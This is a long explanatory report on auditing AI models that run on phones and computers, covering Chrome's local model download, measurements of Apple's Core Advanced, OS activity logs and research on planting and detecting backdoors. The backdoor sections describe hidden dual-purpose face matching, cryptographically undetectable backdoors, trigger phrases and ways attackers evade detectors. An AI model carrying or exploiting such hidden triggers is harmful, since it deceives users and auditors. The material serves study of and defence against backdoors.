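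According to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, a reporter found the same file on a Mac and deleted its folder, but the file came back several minutes later. The file wasn't on a second Mac or a coworker's laptop, but it appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. These checks confirm that Chrome downloads the file on some ordinary computers and replaces it after deletion.

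Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said the model powered scam detection and tools for web developers "without sending your data to the cloud", and Chrome would remove it if the device ran low on resources. In February 2026, Google began adding a switch to Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff had written that home users could stop the downloads only through experimental settings, tools meant for companies or uninstalling Chrome. Engadget said he seemed to have missed the switch, although Google was still rolling it out and some users may not have had it yet.

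Scam detection is a fair reason to install a model in advance. According to PPC Land (2026), the local model can catch scam sites that exist for less than ten minutes, too briefly for Google's servers to list them. A model that started downloading when the user reached such a site would arrive too late. Chrome could still have asked users before downloading the model.

A user who finds the file also can't tell from it which features use the model. According to Hanff, the prominent "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends queries to Google's servers, while the local model powers less visible features such as help with writing. Someone who found the model on their disk might assume that the button used it.

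Hanff later noticed a change in how Chrome described the local model. That Privacy Guy reports that an older version of the setting said Chrome could run AI models "without sending your data to Google servers", and that the newer version leaves those words out. Hanff suggests that the old statement was false, that Google was changing how the model worked, or that its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the promise.

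The change in wording could have a more innocent explanation. For example, websites can use the model through Chrome's developer tools, and a website could send the results to its own servers even if Chrome sent nothing. The change is a good reason to examine Chrome's network traffic while the model runs, but it isn't evidence that any data left the device.

Hanff also claims that the download broke European consent law, which none of his four records can settle. His environmental estimate depends on assumptions too. He multiplies the size of the file by the energy needed to send a gigabyte and the emissions from producing that energy:

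$$4 \text{ GB} \times 0.06\ \frac{\text{kWh}}{\text{GB}} \times 0.25\ \frac{\text{kg}}{\text{kWh}} = 0.06 \text{ kg}.$$

That is 60 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per download, or 30,000 tonnes for 500 million devices. But Google doesn't publish how many devices receive the model, and Hanff offers 100 million, 500 million and one billion as illustrations. He also gives ranges of 0.04 to 0.10 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte and about 0.10 to 0.70 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The total would be 1,600 tonnes with all the lowest values and 280,000 with all the highest. Of these inputs, his measurements support only the download size of four gigabytes.

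### Apple's Core Advanced

Hanff mostly studied how a model reached the device. In October 2026, Simon studied Core Advanced, the larger of Apple's two on-device language models, while it was running. According to Apple, it has 20 billion parameters (essentially, weights) but uses only one to four billion at a time. The full model stays in flash storage, where a computer keeps its files. For each prompt, the Mac loads selected groups of weights, called experts, into its much smaller working memory.

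Apple's license prohibits reverse engineering, so Simon did not open any model files or attach a debugger. He used tools included with macOS to record which parts of which files the Mac read, how much memory and power it used, and what it wrote to the system log. The file tool showed names, positions and sizes, but not contents. He also prompted the model and ran open models on the same MacBook Pro for comparison.

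Simon found a 4.95-gigabyte file that he identified as holding the experts. If it contains nearly all of the 20 billion weights, the average weight takes up about

$$\frac{4.95 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} \times 8}{20 \times 10^9 \text{ weights}} \approx 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Apple must therefore have quantized the model heavily. If a company has published the number of weights in a model, an auditor can infer heavy quantization from the file's size without reading the weights.

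Two seconds after a long request, Core Advanced and its safety models were using 2.0 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). An open model of similar size used about 15 gibibytes. This fits Apple's account of a model that stays mostly in storage. An auditor who looked only at memory would have guessed that the model was several times smaller than it is.

Apple says the model reselects its experts "periodically" while writing. Simon measured the interval at about 32 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model handles one at a time.

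Power readings showed that the model ran on the Neural Engine, Apple's name for its NPU, which drew 4.2 watts while the model processed a prompt and 3.8 watts while it generated text. The graphics chip stayed idle. On 20 math problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the best open version that Simon tested, but it came last of four in math. A model can use less energy by giving shorter answers as well as by running more efficiently.

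A power reading for the whole Neural Engine also doesn't show which app is using it. If one app were summarizing an email while another analyzed a photo, the reading would show only their combined power use.

Simon also found that a separate process runs alongside the main model. It uses 0.7 of the 2.0 gibibytes and holds two safety models with 300 million parameters each, a safety classifier and a guard for images. Simon concludes from their names that they screen requests. The system log also mentions a text sanitizer and a list of forbidden output tokens, but it doesn't show which process uses them.

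These extra parts complicate a black-box test. If Core Advanced refuses a request, the auditor can't tell from the reply whether the refusal came from the main model or a safety model. Simon adds that Apple can update the safety models separately, so a prompt that worked last month might fail today even though the main model's weights haven't changed.

The version of Core Advanced available to apps includes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job. Apple's own features may use different adapters, so an auditor who tested the version for apps couldn't assume that Siri would give the same answers.

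Apple hasn't published a model card (a developer's usual description of a model) for Core Advanced. Simon compiled one from the outside, marking whether each line came from Apple, his measurements, his inferences or third parties. He measured memory, power and file sizes. He inferred from their names what the safety models do, and did the same for a small "draft" model, which seems to guess upcoming tokens for the main model to check. Where Apple gives no reason for a design choice, Simon labels his own explanation "Assumption". One assumption is that Apple retrains its adapters for each new version of the operating system.

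The model's origins are harder to establish. Apple says it built Core Advanced in collaboration with Google. Simon found that its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. He considers this the only part of Google's contribution that an outsider can measure. The match is good evidence of a connection, but models with the same vocabulary can have entirely different weights.

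Simon's results come from one powerful laptop and may differ on other Macs. But he published his scripts and data, so others can repeat the measurements. That makes his model card easier to check than most statements companies make about their own models.

Bryngelson (2026) went further in *Apple Neural Engine*, analyzing Apple's private software as well as measuring the hardware. The guide covers many generations of Apple chips, but Bryngelson directly measured only two, the M1 and M5. Like Simon, Bryngelson labels each claim, here as measured, derived from Apple's code or predicted. The guide explains how work reaches the Neural Engine and how much energy that work uses, which could help auditors interpret power readings, but it doesn't provide a way to monitor what apps do with their models.

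### What a system log can leave open

Logs can also help establish whether a feature runs locally. Apple handles some AI requests on the device and sends others to Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI. In *IQ Check*, boberito (2025), an administrator of Apple computers, describes a catalog of AI features found in the diagnostic files that a Mac can produce. The catalog lists the models each feature needs and marks those that run on Apple's servers.

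In an earlier test, boberito had used Smart Replies, which suggests answers to messages, without seeing it contact Apple's servers, although the catalog showed that it could. The test recorded what the feature did on one occasion, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have wrongly concluded that Smart Replies always runs locally. The catalog listed what the feature might need, but not how often it contacts the servers, if ever.

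The names in such files can also be hard to interpret. boberito could match some entries to familiar features but not others, and suspected that a few belonged to features Apple hadn't released yet.

### SafetyCore and the fear of scanning

In early 2025, many Android users noticed a new service called Android System SafetyCore on their phones. Google had announced it in October 2024 as part of a plan to protect people who use Google Messages, its texting app, from scams and unwanted images. Some users feared that it was searching their phones for prohibited material, as Apple had planned to do with NeuralHash.

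According to The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025), Google replied that SafetyCore classifies content only when an app asks it to, through a feature users can choose to turn on. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* adds that classification happens entirely on the phone and that Google doesn't receive the content or the results. Google Messages, for example, uses SafetyCore to blur images that may contain nudity.

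The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, came to the same conclusion. In a post that Rossmann Group dates to February 8, 2025, they wrote that SafetyCore doesn't scan people's phones and report what it finds to Google or anyone else. It provides models that other apps can use to identify things like spam, scams and malware. GrapheneOS has no commercial interest in defending Google and doesn't include SafetyCore in its system. But its developers regretted that neither the service nor its models were open source.

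Google and GrapheneOS are probably right in their conclusion, but neither presented measurements that would let others confirm it. Google says public transparency logs verify its claims about the SafetyCore package. Such a log can help identify the package, but it can't show which apps have used SafetyCore or what they did with the results.

GrapheneOS also made a stronger claim, that SafetyCore can't be used to detect and report illegal content. A model that recognizes nudity is certainly a poor substitute for one that matches known abuse images, and would lead to many more false accusations. But Google's promise not to collect the results doesn't stop another company's app from requesting a classification and sending the result to its own server.

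An auditor could monitor the phone's network traffic. If SafetyCore or the app sent data each time it classified a picture, that would be suspicious even if encryption hid the contents. If the classification still worked with the phone offline, the model must have run locally.

A lack of suspicious traffic would be less informative, because an app can store its results and send them hours later among ordinary messages. The results can also be too small to detect by watching how much data the app sends. Instagram's ten highest scores would fit in about 60 bytes, with two bytes to identify each concept and four for its score, whereas a photo often takes up several million bytes.

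### What phones and computers report to their users

Apple, Google and Microsoft give users some information about what apps do with their data. Apple's *About App Privacy Report* describes an iPhone and iPad feature that records how often each app used things like the camera, microphone and photos in the past seven days. The feature also lists the internet domains each app contacted. Users have to turn it on first.

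This report might have helped a careful user notice SparkCat, malware that searched people's photos for cryptocurrency recovery phrases, because a food delivery app that kept opening the photo library and contacting an unfamiliar domain would look odd. But the report wouldn't have shown that the app was reading text in the photos. It would have helped even less with Instagram, because people expect Instagram to open their photos and contact its own servers.

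Apple has a separate report for its own AI features. Apple says the report lists requests the device sent to Private Cloud Compute and, in some cases, to outside AI services the user has connected. On a Mac, it covers either the last 15 minutes or the last seven days. The report is useful for checking whether data left the device, but it omits requests handled locally, so it would be empty if Core Advanced handled every request on the device.

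On Android, Google runs several of its AI features in Private Compute Core, an isolated part of the operating system. One is Live Caption, which adds subtitles to speech. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) explains that the features have no direct internet access. Anything they send has to pass through software whose source code Google has published, so outsiders can inspect that code even though many of the features are proprietary.

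Users can also see some of this traffic. Google's *Check your Android System Intelligence network data usage* describes a log of what the features upload and download. The log is off by default, and users have to enable developer mode to reach it.

In August 2026, Google tested a more prominent version, a menu for logging data that leaves Private Compute Core (Android Authority, 2026, *New Android 17 QPR2 feature*). The basic log covers up to three days, and a detailed one up to 12 hours. The same test version of Android had a dashboard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (Mehta, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*). Google released the finished update on November 10 (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 is here*), but features in test versions don't always reach the public.

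These logs make Google's system features easier to check. They don't cover a model bundled with TikTok or a photo app, because that model runs inside the app rather than in Private Compute Core.

Windows comes closest to showing which app ran which model. A page in its settings shows which apps have asked to use Windows' own text and image models in the last seven days, and users can block an app from using them. The tutorial *See Text and Image Generation Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11* says the page covers third-party apps.

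In August 2026, screenshots of this page spread online as supposed proof that Windows was secretly running AI and slowing down people's computers. Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Text and image generation privacy page* (2026) pointed out that the screenshots showed zero requests. The listed apps were allowed to use the models but hadn't done so. Microsoft made this easy to misread by leaving the list of permitted apps visible and putting the record of recent requests in a collapsed section at the bottom.

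Windows Latest also turned the setting off and on and saw no change in memory use. That test is weak evidence, because the computer didn't have the NPU that most of these features require. The zero in the screenshots is better evidence, but only for the models that Windows provides, because an app could run its own embedded model without adding to the count.

None of these reports shows a user which app ran which model on what data. The Windows page lists the app, the general kind of model, and the number of requests, but not what the requests contained. Apple's App Privacy Report shows what kind of data an app opened, but not whether a model processed it. A user who checked every available report still couldn't have learned that Instagram was scoring their photos for 512 concepts.

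### Could a device record every run?

A fuller record would be fairly easy to provide for system models. Apps can't use Core Advanced directly. According to Simon, they send requests to an Apple service, which opens a session with the model. Apple could therefore list each app's requests, much as Microsoft already does.

Embedded models are harder to track. Apple could record each time an app loads a model through Core ML, Apple's standard software for running models. Core ML is also the only supported way for an app to use the Neural Engine, so the record would include many demanding models. But Bryngelson shows that software can reach the Neural Engine by an undocumented route, and an app can always run a model on the main processor with its own runtime. The calculations of a private runtime like TikTok's would look much like the rest of the app's work to the operating system.

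West and colleagues built a modified version of Android that could detect a model in a private runtime, but interpreting the system's records by hand for every app on an ordinary phone would be impractical.

A complete record would also create a privacy problem. If it included the data each model processed, it would contain people's photos, messages and speech, and anyone who got hold of the phone might be able to read it. Google's test version of Android warns users that the detailed log may contain sensitive personal information.

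A more limited record could list the app, the model's hash, the time and the type of input, such as "camera" or "photos", without including the data itself. It would still have shown TikTok's users that a model ran whenever the camera was open.

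## Can deliberately planted behavior be found in a model?

A log of every run would show when an app used a model, but not whether somebody had trained the model to perform a second task. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) built an image matcher that also recognized one chosen person to test how well someone could hide a second task, in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*.

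### An image matcher with a second purpose

Their matcher does the same kind of work as Apple's NeuralHash, although it isn't Apple's model. It turns a picture into a list of 256 numbers and compares the list with those of known illegal images in a database. If $H(X)$ is the list for picture $X$ and $d_i$ is the list for image $i$ in the database, the system flags the picture when

$$\text{distance}(H(X), d_i) < T$$

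for any $i$, where $T$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. An ordinary matcher is meant to put only copies of the same picture close together. The dual-purpose matcher does the same with different photos of the chosen person. If the database contains one suitable entry, the system flags new photos of that person as well as copies of illegal images. The researchers showed that this entry could come from a picture that looked as if it belonged in the database, so someone checking the images by eye would probably notice nothing.

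They trained ten ordinary matchers and ten dual-purpose ones, each of the latter for a different target. These are the median results:

| Test | Ordinary matcher | Dual-purpose matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-detection score, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Share of copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| False alarms per million unrelated pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |
| New photos of other people recognized | 1.1% | 0.5% |
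| New photos of the target recognized | 1.2% | 67.2% |

The copy-detection score summarizes how well a matcher separates copies from other pictures across all thresholds. For the last two rows, the researchers put known photos of a person in the database and counted how many new photos of the same person the matcher flagged.

Only the last row would alert an auditor. An auditor who tested the matcher on its advertised job would find it as good as the ordinary one. One who suspected face recognition and tried photos of many people would find it slightly worse at recognizing them. Jain and colleagues also compared the numbers passing between the model's layers for pictures with and without faces, and saw no noticeable difference. They don't claim that the second purpose is undetectable. An auditor who had photos of the target would find it easily, but would first have to know whom to look for.

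The second purpose was also hard to remove by accident. With a much stricter threshold, the dual-purpose matchers still found 65.5% of the target's photos, while the ordinary ones typically found none. A single model trained for all ten targets recognized 51.3% of their photos and was no worse at finding copies.

The matcher would be a crude surveillance tool. Results varied a good deal between targets, and typically about half of the photos it matched to the target showed someone or something else. But the researchers assumed that whoever supplied the matcher would also see the flagged photos, and a person could sort those quickly.

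### Backdoors in phone models

The target's face works like a backdoor trigger. Other researchers have planted backdoors with more conventional triggers in models made for phones, including models extracted from apps, and a survey by Huang and colleagues summarizes the results. Some triggers are invisible to the eye and differ from picture to picture. In another experiment, researchers altered selected weights to change the model's behavior on chosen inputs without reducing its ordinary accuracy. One backdoor had no effect until the model was quantized, so an auditor should test the quantized file.

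The survey casts doubt on how practical these attacks are for outsiders. Anyone can alter a model on their own phone, but to harm other people, an attacker has to get the altered model onto their phones, for example in a repackaged copy of the app. The attacker may also have to get the trigger in front of the victim's camera, and users normally choose where to point their cameras.

A developer or a supplier of finished models would face fewer of these obstacles. They could plant the backdoor during training and ship it in a properly signed file. If the trigger were a person's face, users would supply it whenever they photographed that person.

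Huang and colleagues list no case of a backdoored model in an app that people had installed from a store. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people check the models in store apps for backdoors. But criminals may also have had little need for backdoored models. The thieves behind SparkCat stole recovery phrases using ordinary malicious code and a text-recognition model that had no backdoor.

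### How many pictures would a tester need?

Suppose that a trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of all pictures, and a tester tries $n$ pictures chosen at random. Each picture lacks the trigger with probability $1-p$, so all of them lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

West and colleagues analyzed 44,903 images in their test of TikTok's model. If a trigger occurred in one image in a million, that many random images would have had about a 4.4% chance of including it:

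$$1-(1-0.000001)^{44{,}903} \approx 0.044.$$

A 95% chance of finding a trigger would take about three million images. This figure is only an illustration, because the researchers were measuring the accuracy of age and sex estimates, not looking for triggers. They reported no sign that the model had one.

The same formula shows what a clean result can rule out. If 44,903 random images produced no misbehavior, a tester could rule out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that occur in more than about one image in 15,000. An attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger. It could even be a pattern that never occurs in natural photographs, in which case $p$ is zero and no number of such photographs would reveal it.

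The formula also assumes that the tester recognizes the misbehavior. An insult displayed by a face filter would be easy to recognize, but a trigger that made an age model add ten years to one face would be much harder to spot, because TikTok's model made errors that large without any known sabotage.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a tester cannot find some backdoors even by choosing inputs cleverly or studying the weights.

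The paper's example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. Honest training produces a classifier $h$, which answers yes or no, while dishonest training produces a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the answer to any application by changing the application very slightly. The company could then sell approvals by telling each customer which digits of the requested amount to change.

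The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives almost the same results for honest and dishonest classifiers:

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]\bigr| \approx 0.$$

Here $D(h)=1$ means the test reports a backdoor. "Efficient" means the computing time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger, which excludes a test that tries every possible key.

If a tester can only supply inputs and read answers, the theorem applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor works only on inputs that contain the equivalent of a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the private key. Even a tester who could query both the original classifier and the backdoored one couldn't feasibly find an input on which they disagree. Black-box testing therefore can't rule out such a backdoor in a phone app's classifier. The proof doesn't show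 that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who could read the model file.

The theorem is much narrower when the tester has all the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer, trained by methods that start from random features of the input. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that no efficient program can solve certain problems, some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and others about finding a faint pattern in random data. Modern vision models on phones usually have many layers, so this part of the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

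*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. In its construction, honestly and dishonestly trained models are so alike statistically that nobody could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The person who trained the dishonest version can make very different inputs produce nearly identical outputs, which nobody else can feasibly do. In an image matcher, that person could use this ability to create false matches.

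This result also requires the first layer to compress its input and to consist of random weights that training never changes. The later layers must roughly preserve how far apart two inputs are. Inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. The condition on the first layer probably excludes most models in phone apps, because developers normally train that layer too.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. The backdoor was well hidden, but someone without the key could efficiently produce stronger changes in the model's answers than the key's owner could, so the key gave its owner no special power.

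How the backdoor gets into the model matters as well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some training examples, perhaps by slipping mislabeled pictures into a public dataset. Call the attacker's labeled examples $S$. Training on $S$ produces a model that reacts to triggers and ignores other inputs. But anyone with a similar set of examples could run the same training and get a trigger detector:

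$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x),$$

where $B$ reports whether the backdoor reacts to input $x$. If the rule for recognizing triggers is easy enough for the attacker's training to learn, it is easy enough for a defender's training to learn. If it is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way in the first place. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

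This limits where the 2022 theorem applies but doesn't contradict it, because the loan company tampers with random numbers instead of labels. Someone who poisons a public dataset's labels can't achieve cryptographic secrecy, but a supplier who controls the whole training process might. An auditor would also struggle with Kaneko's method, because it requires as many labeled examples of triggers as the attacker used, and most auditors would start with none.

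### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to neutralize backdoors that nobody can detect, and compares it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The method is easiest to follow with arithmetic. Imagine a calculator that adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99. It gives wrong answers to 15% of problems, and someone has made sure that $7+5$ is one of them. A careful user never enters $7+5$. They pick a random number, say 40, and enter three other problems:

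$$7+40=47, \qquad 5-40=65, \qquad 47+65=12.$$

The random number cancels out, leaving the right answer. If errors fall at random among the other problems, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer soon makes a mistake very unlikely.

This works because addition lets the user replace one problem with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. The defender needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and makes an assumption about the task but not about whether the model contains planted behavior.

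A model that calculates a simple risk score might meet that assumption. A face recognition model is much less likely to, because there is no known way to replace a photo with several random photos and combine the results into the right answer for the original. The 2024 work shows that some undetectable backdoors can be removed, but it doesn't yet offer a practical way to remove one from an app's vision model.

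The 2022 paper also considered other remedies. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Training the model a little more may not help, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

### What detectors have found

The theorems describe the best an attacker could do. Many backdoors in the research literature are less carefully hidden, and researchers have had some success finding them.

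The longest effort was TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model file. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but it works much less well on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the misbehavior. It requires more computing but was arguably more successful in the program's tests.

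The result for weight analysis is encouraging for phone apps, which often use small models. But detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models. The program also found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses without sabotage, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, so a detector may flag a model that nobody tampered with. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing planted behavior and securing today's large language models to be unsolved problems.

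In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor especially well. The scanner gets a model to repeat memorized text and picks out phrases that recur. It then checks whether any of these phrases affects the model the way triggers usually do, for example by making its responses far more predictable. The user needs the complete model files but doesn't have to know the trigger or the hidden behavior.

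*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$.

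Triggers are often imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model family that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for this, with 270 million parameters, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Ordinary testing also finds imprecise triggers more easily, because more inputs set off the backdoor and the $p$ in the sampling formula is larger. But the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size, so backdoors in small models aren't necessarily easier to find this way.

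*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds. The company hadn't tried it on models that handle images as well as text.

The scanner also depends on memorization, which isn't guaranteed. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained. They instead take a separate model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden behavior, because ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and examines those on which the two models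 differ most.

One test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. The difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above its usual level on prompts containing the trigger, and 3.7 on prompts close to it. The smaller figure matters more in practice because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to try something close to it than to hit it exactly.

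The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for each of the eight backdoored models in the main results. But someone still has to read the top prompts and decide whether anything is wrong, so there is no simple false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's. The researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts, which may not be true for a more unusual trigger. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the smaller model in Palabrita, the word game.

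The newest of these methods doesn't run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with the user. That phrase has four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so a tester guessing four-token phrases would have about six billion billion to try.

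Khilar subtracts the weights of the original public model from those of the suspect and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token. These raw scores are of little use, because two clean models produced quite similar ones, with a correlation of 0.78. Most of the pattern comes from the original model and not from anything that either version learned. The solution is to compare each token's score with its usual score in clean versions:

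$$z = \frac{\text{score in suspect} - \text{average score in clean models}}{\text{standard deviation in clean models}}.$$

The token with the highest $z$ in the Peru model was "ledger". The method ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were tested across two kinds of model, one with 360 million parameters. An adjusted version flagged none of six clean models. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

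The auditor needs the original model and about five clean versions of it. This is realistic for some apps, because developers often adapt public models. Detection also seems to be easier in small models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with seven billion, not far above guessing.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a simple classifier used a model's activations to distinguish inputs that triggered a backdoor from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 99%. The classifier's training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. A developer could use such a classifier to monitor a model during use, but it is less useful for ruling out a backdoor beforehand, because it has nothing to detect until someone supplies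 the trigger.

Results in harder tests are less encouraging. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the hidden behavior was and only had to find the situation that set it off, an advantage most auditors wouldn't have. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of techniques on a common benchmark that includes one backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. An auditor with only a flag would have trouble persuading a developer or an app store to act, especially if the developer could plausibly call it a false alarm.

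A blind audit is closer to examining an unfamiliar app, because nobody tells the auditors what kind of behavior to look for. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this work as feasible but labor-intensive, and mention that researchers practice on models trained to keep a secret.

### Would these detectors work on a phone's models?

Khilar and Haselhorst and colleagues list no test models from phone apps. Microsoft describes testing open language models, some small enough for a phone, rather than the packaged files that apps install. Bullwinkel's team trained some of the backdoors using four-bit and eight-bit methods, which differs from scanning a model that a developer has quantized for release.

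Quantization rounds the model's weights, changing most of them slightly, so subtracting the original model's weights would reveal changes from rounding as well as from training. Microsoft's scanner might work better because it relies on what the model writes, but only if the quantized model still repeats its memorized examples.

Many embedded models also don't process language. A scanner that looks for memorized phrases won't work on a model that takes a photo and returns 512 scores. TrojAI's work on images is a better starting point for those models, but weight analysis still requires access to the weights, and trigger inversion usually does too. An auditor who can run a model but can't read its weights can only use black-box testing, where a rare trigger is hardest to find.

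## Can audits keep up as local models become standard?

West and colleagues needed two weeks to show their test photographs to TikTok's age and sex model. If someone ran a test of that length on each of the 1,511 Android apps in which Ren and colleagues confirmed on-device AI, one app after another, it would take

$$1{,}511 \times 2 \text{ weeks} = 3{,}022 \text{ weeks} \approx 58 \text{ years}.$$

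That figure does not include the tracing that had to come first. The researchers spent about two years on just two apps, including the interviews with users, according to Communications of the ACM. The scrambled names in an app's code can also differ between versions and even between devices, so the researchers had to adapt their tools to each copy. A new version may therefore need more tracing as well as another two weeks of photographs.

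Testing is easier to speed up. With 100 phones working in parallel, the 58 years would shrink to about seven months. An auditor could also ask a narrower question. West and colleagues collected 44,903 usable results, about 134 an hour, which let them compare ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose an auditor only wanted to know how often a model gets the age wrong in each of nine age ranges, to within five percentage points. At the usual 95% confidence, each range would need about

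$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

images. That makes 3,465 images in all, or about 26 hours at TikTok's rate.

| Check | One app | 1,511 apps, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm by hand that an AI feature exists | 7 minutes | 176 hours |
| Measure errors in nine age ranges | 26 hours | 4.5 years |
| Repeat the full TikTok photograph test | 2 weeks | 58 years |

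Seven minutes was the least time Ren's team spent on any app. None of the three checks would show where a model's outputs go. Finding that out takes skilled people, and buying more phones doesn't help.

### How much is there to check?

42matters' *Store Stats for Mobile Apps* (2026) counted 2,378,163 apps on Google Play and 2,398,713 in the App Store on June 17, 2026. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives a lower total for its own store, 2,172,472. Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025, about 175,000 a week, and rejected 2.1 million. Many submissions were updates or repeat attempts by the same developers.

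The load has since more than doubled. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had handled an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the 12 weeks before October 20 (*App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood*, 2026). It said reviews took 1.5 days on average, and 14 hours for minor updates. Several small and mid-sized game studios said they had waited weeks, although Google Play was as quick as ever. Both accounts could be true, because Apple prioritizes updates to existing apps and an average can include some very long waits.

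AI coding tools, which let people with little programming experience make apps, seem to be the main cause of the rise in new apps. Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that about 600,000 new apps were released in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that downloads rose by only 2% in that half-year. Much of the extra work for reviewers therefore probably comes from apps that hardly anyone installs.

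The surveys of embedded models are too old to show how many of these apps use local models now. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) looked at 178,637 apps that had appeared in the store's top charts since October 9 and found that 9.8% mentioned AI in their name or at the start of their description. In Graphics & Design, 43% did. The true share of apps with local models could be higher or lower, because some of the apps that mention AI must run it on a server, while an app that scores photos in the background has no reason to advertise it.

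Even a short check would require many reviewers at this volume. If one submission in ten contained a model and a person needed an hour to examine each model, Apple would have 37,800 extra hours of work a week, enough for 945 full-time employees.

Audit results also go out of date when an app changes its model. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the updated AI apps they examined had changed their models. iPhones install app updates automatically by default, and Apple counted an average of 46.6 billion automatic updates a week in 2025. Most users of a popular app could therefore get an untested model without doing anything.

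Other apps hardly change. Obelisk Club found that 20.3% of charting apps had gone a year or more without an update, and 9.8% more than three years. If such an app includes its model in the package, one audit could stay valid for a long time. But if the audit finds a fault, there may be no developer left to fix it.

### One audit for many apps

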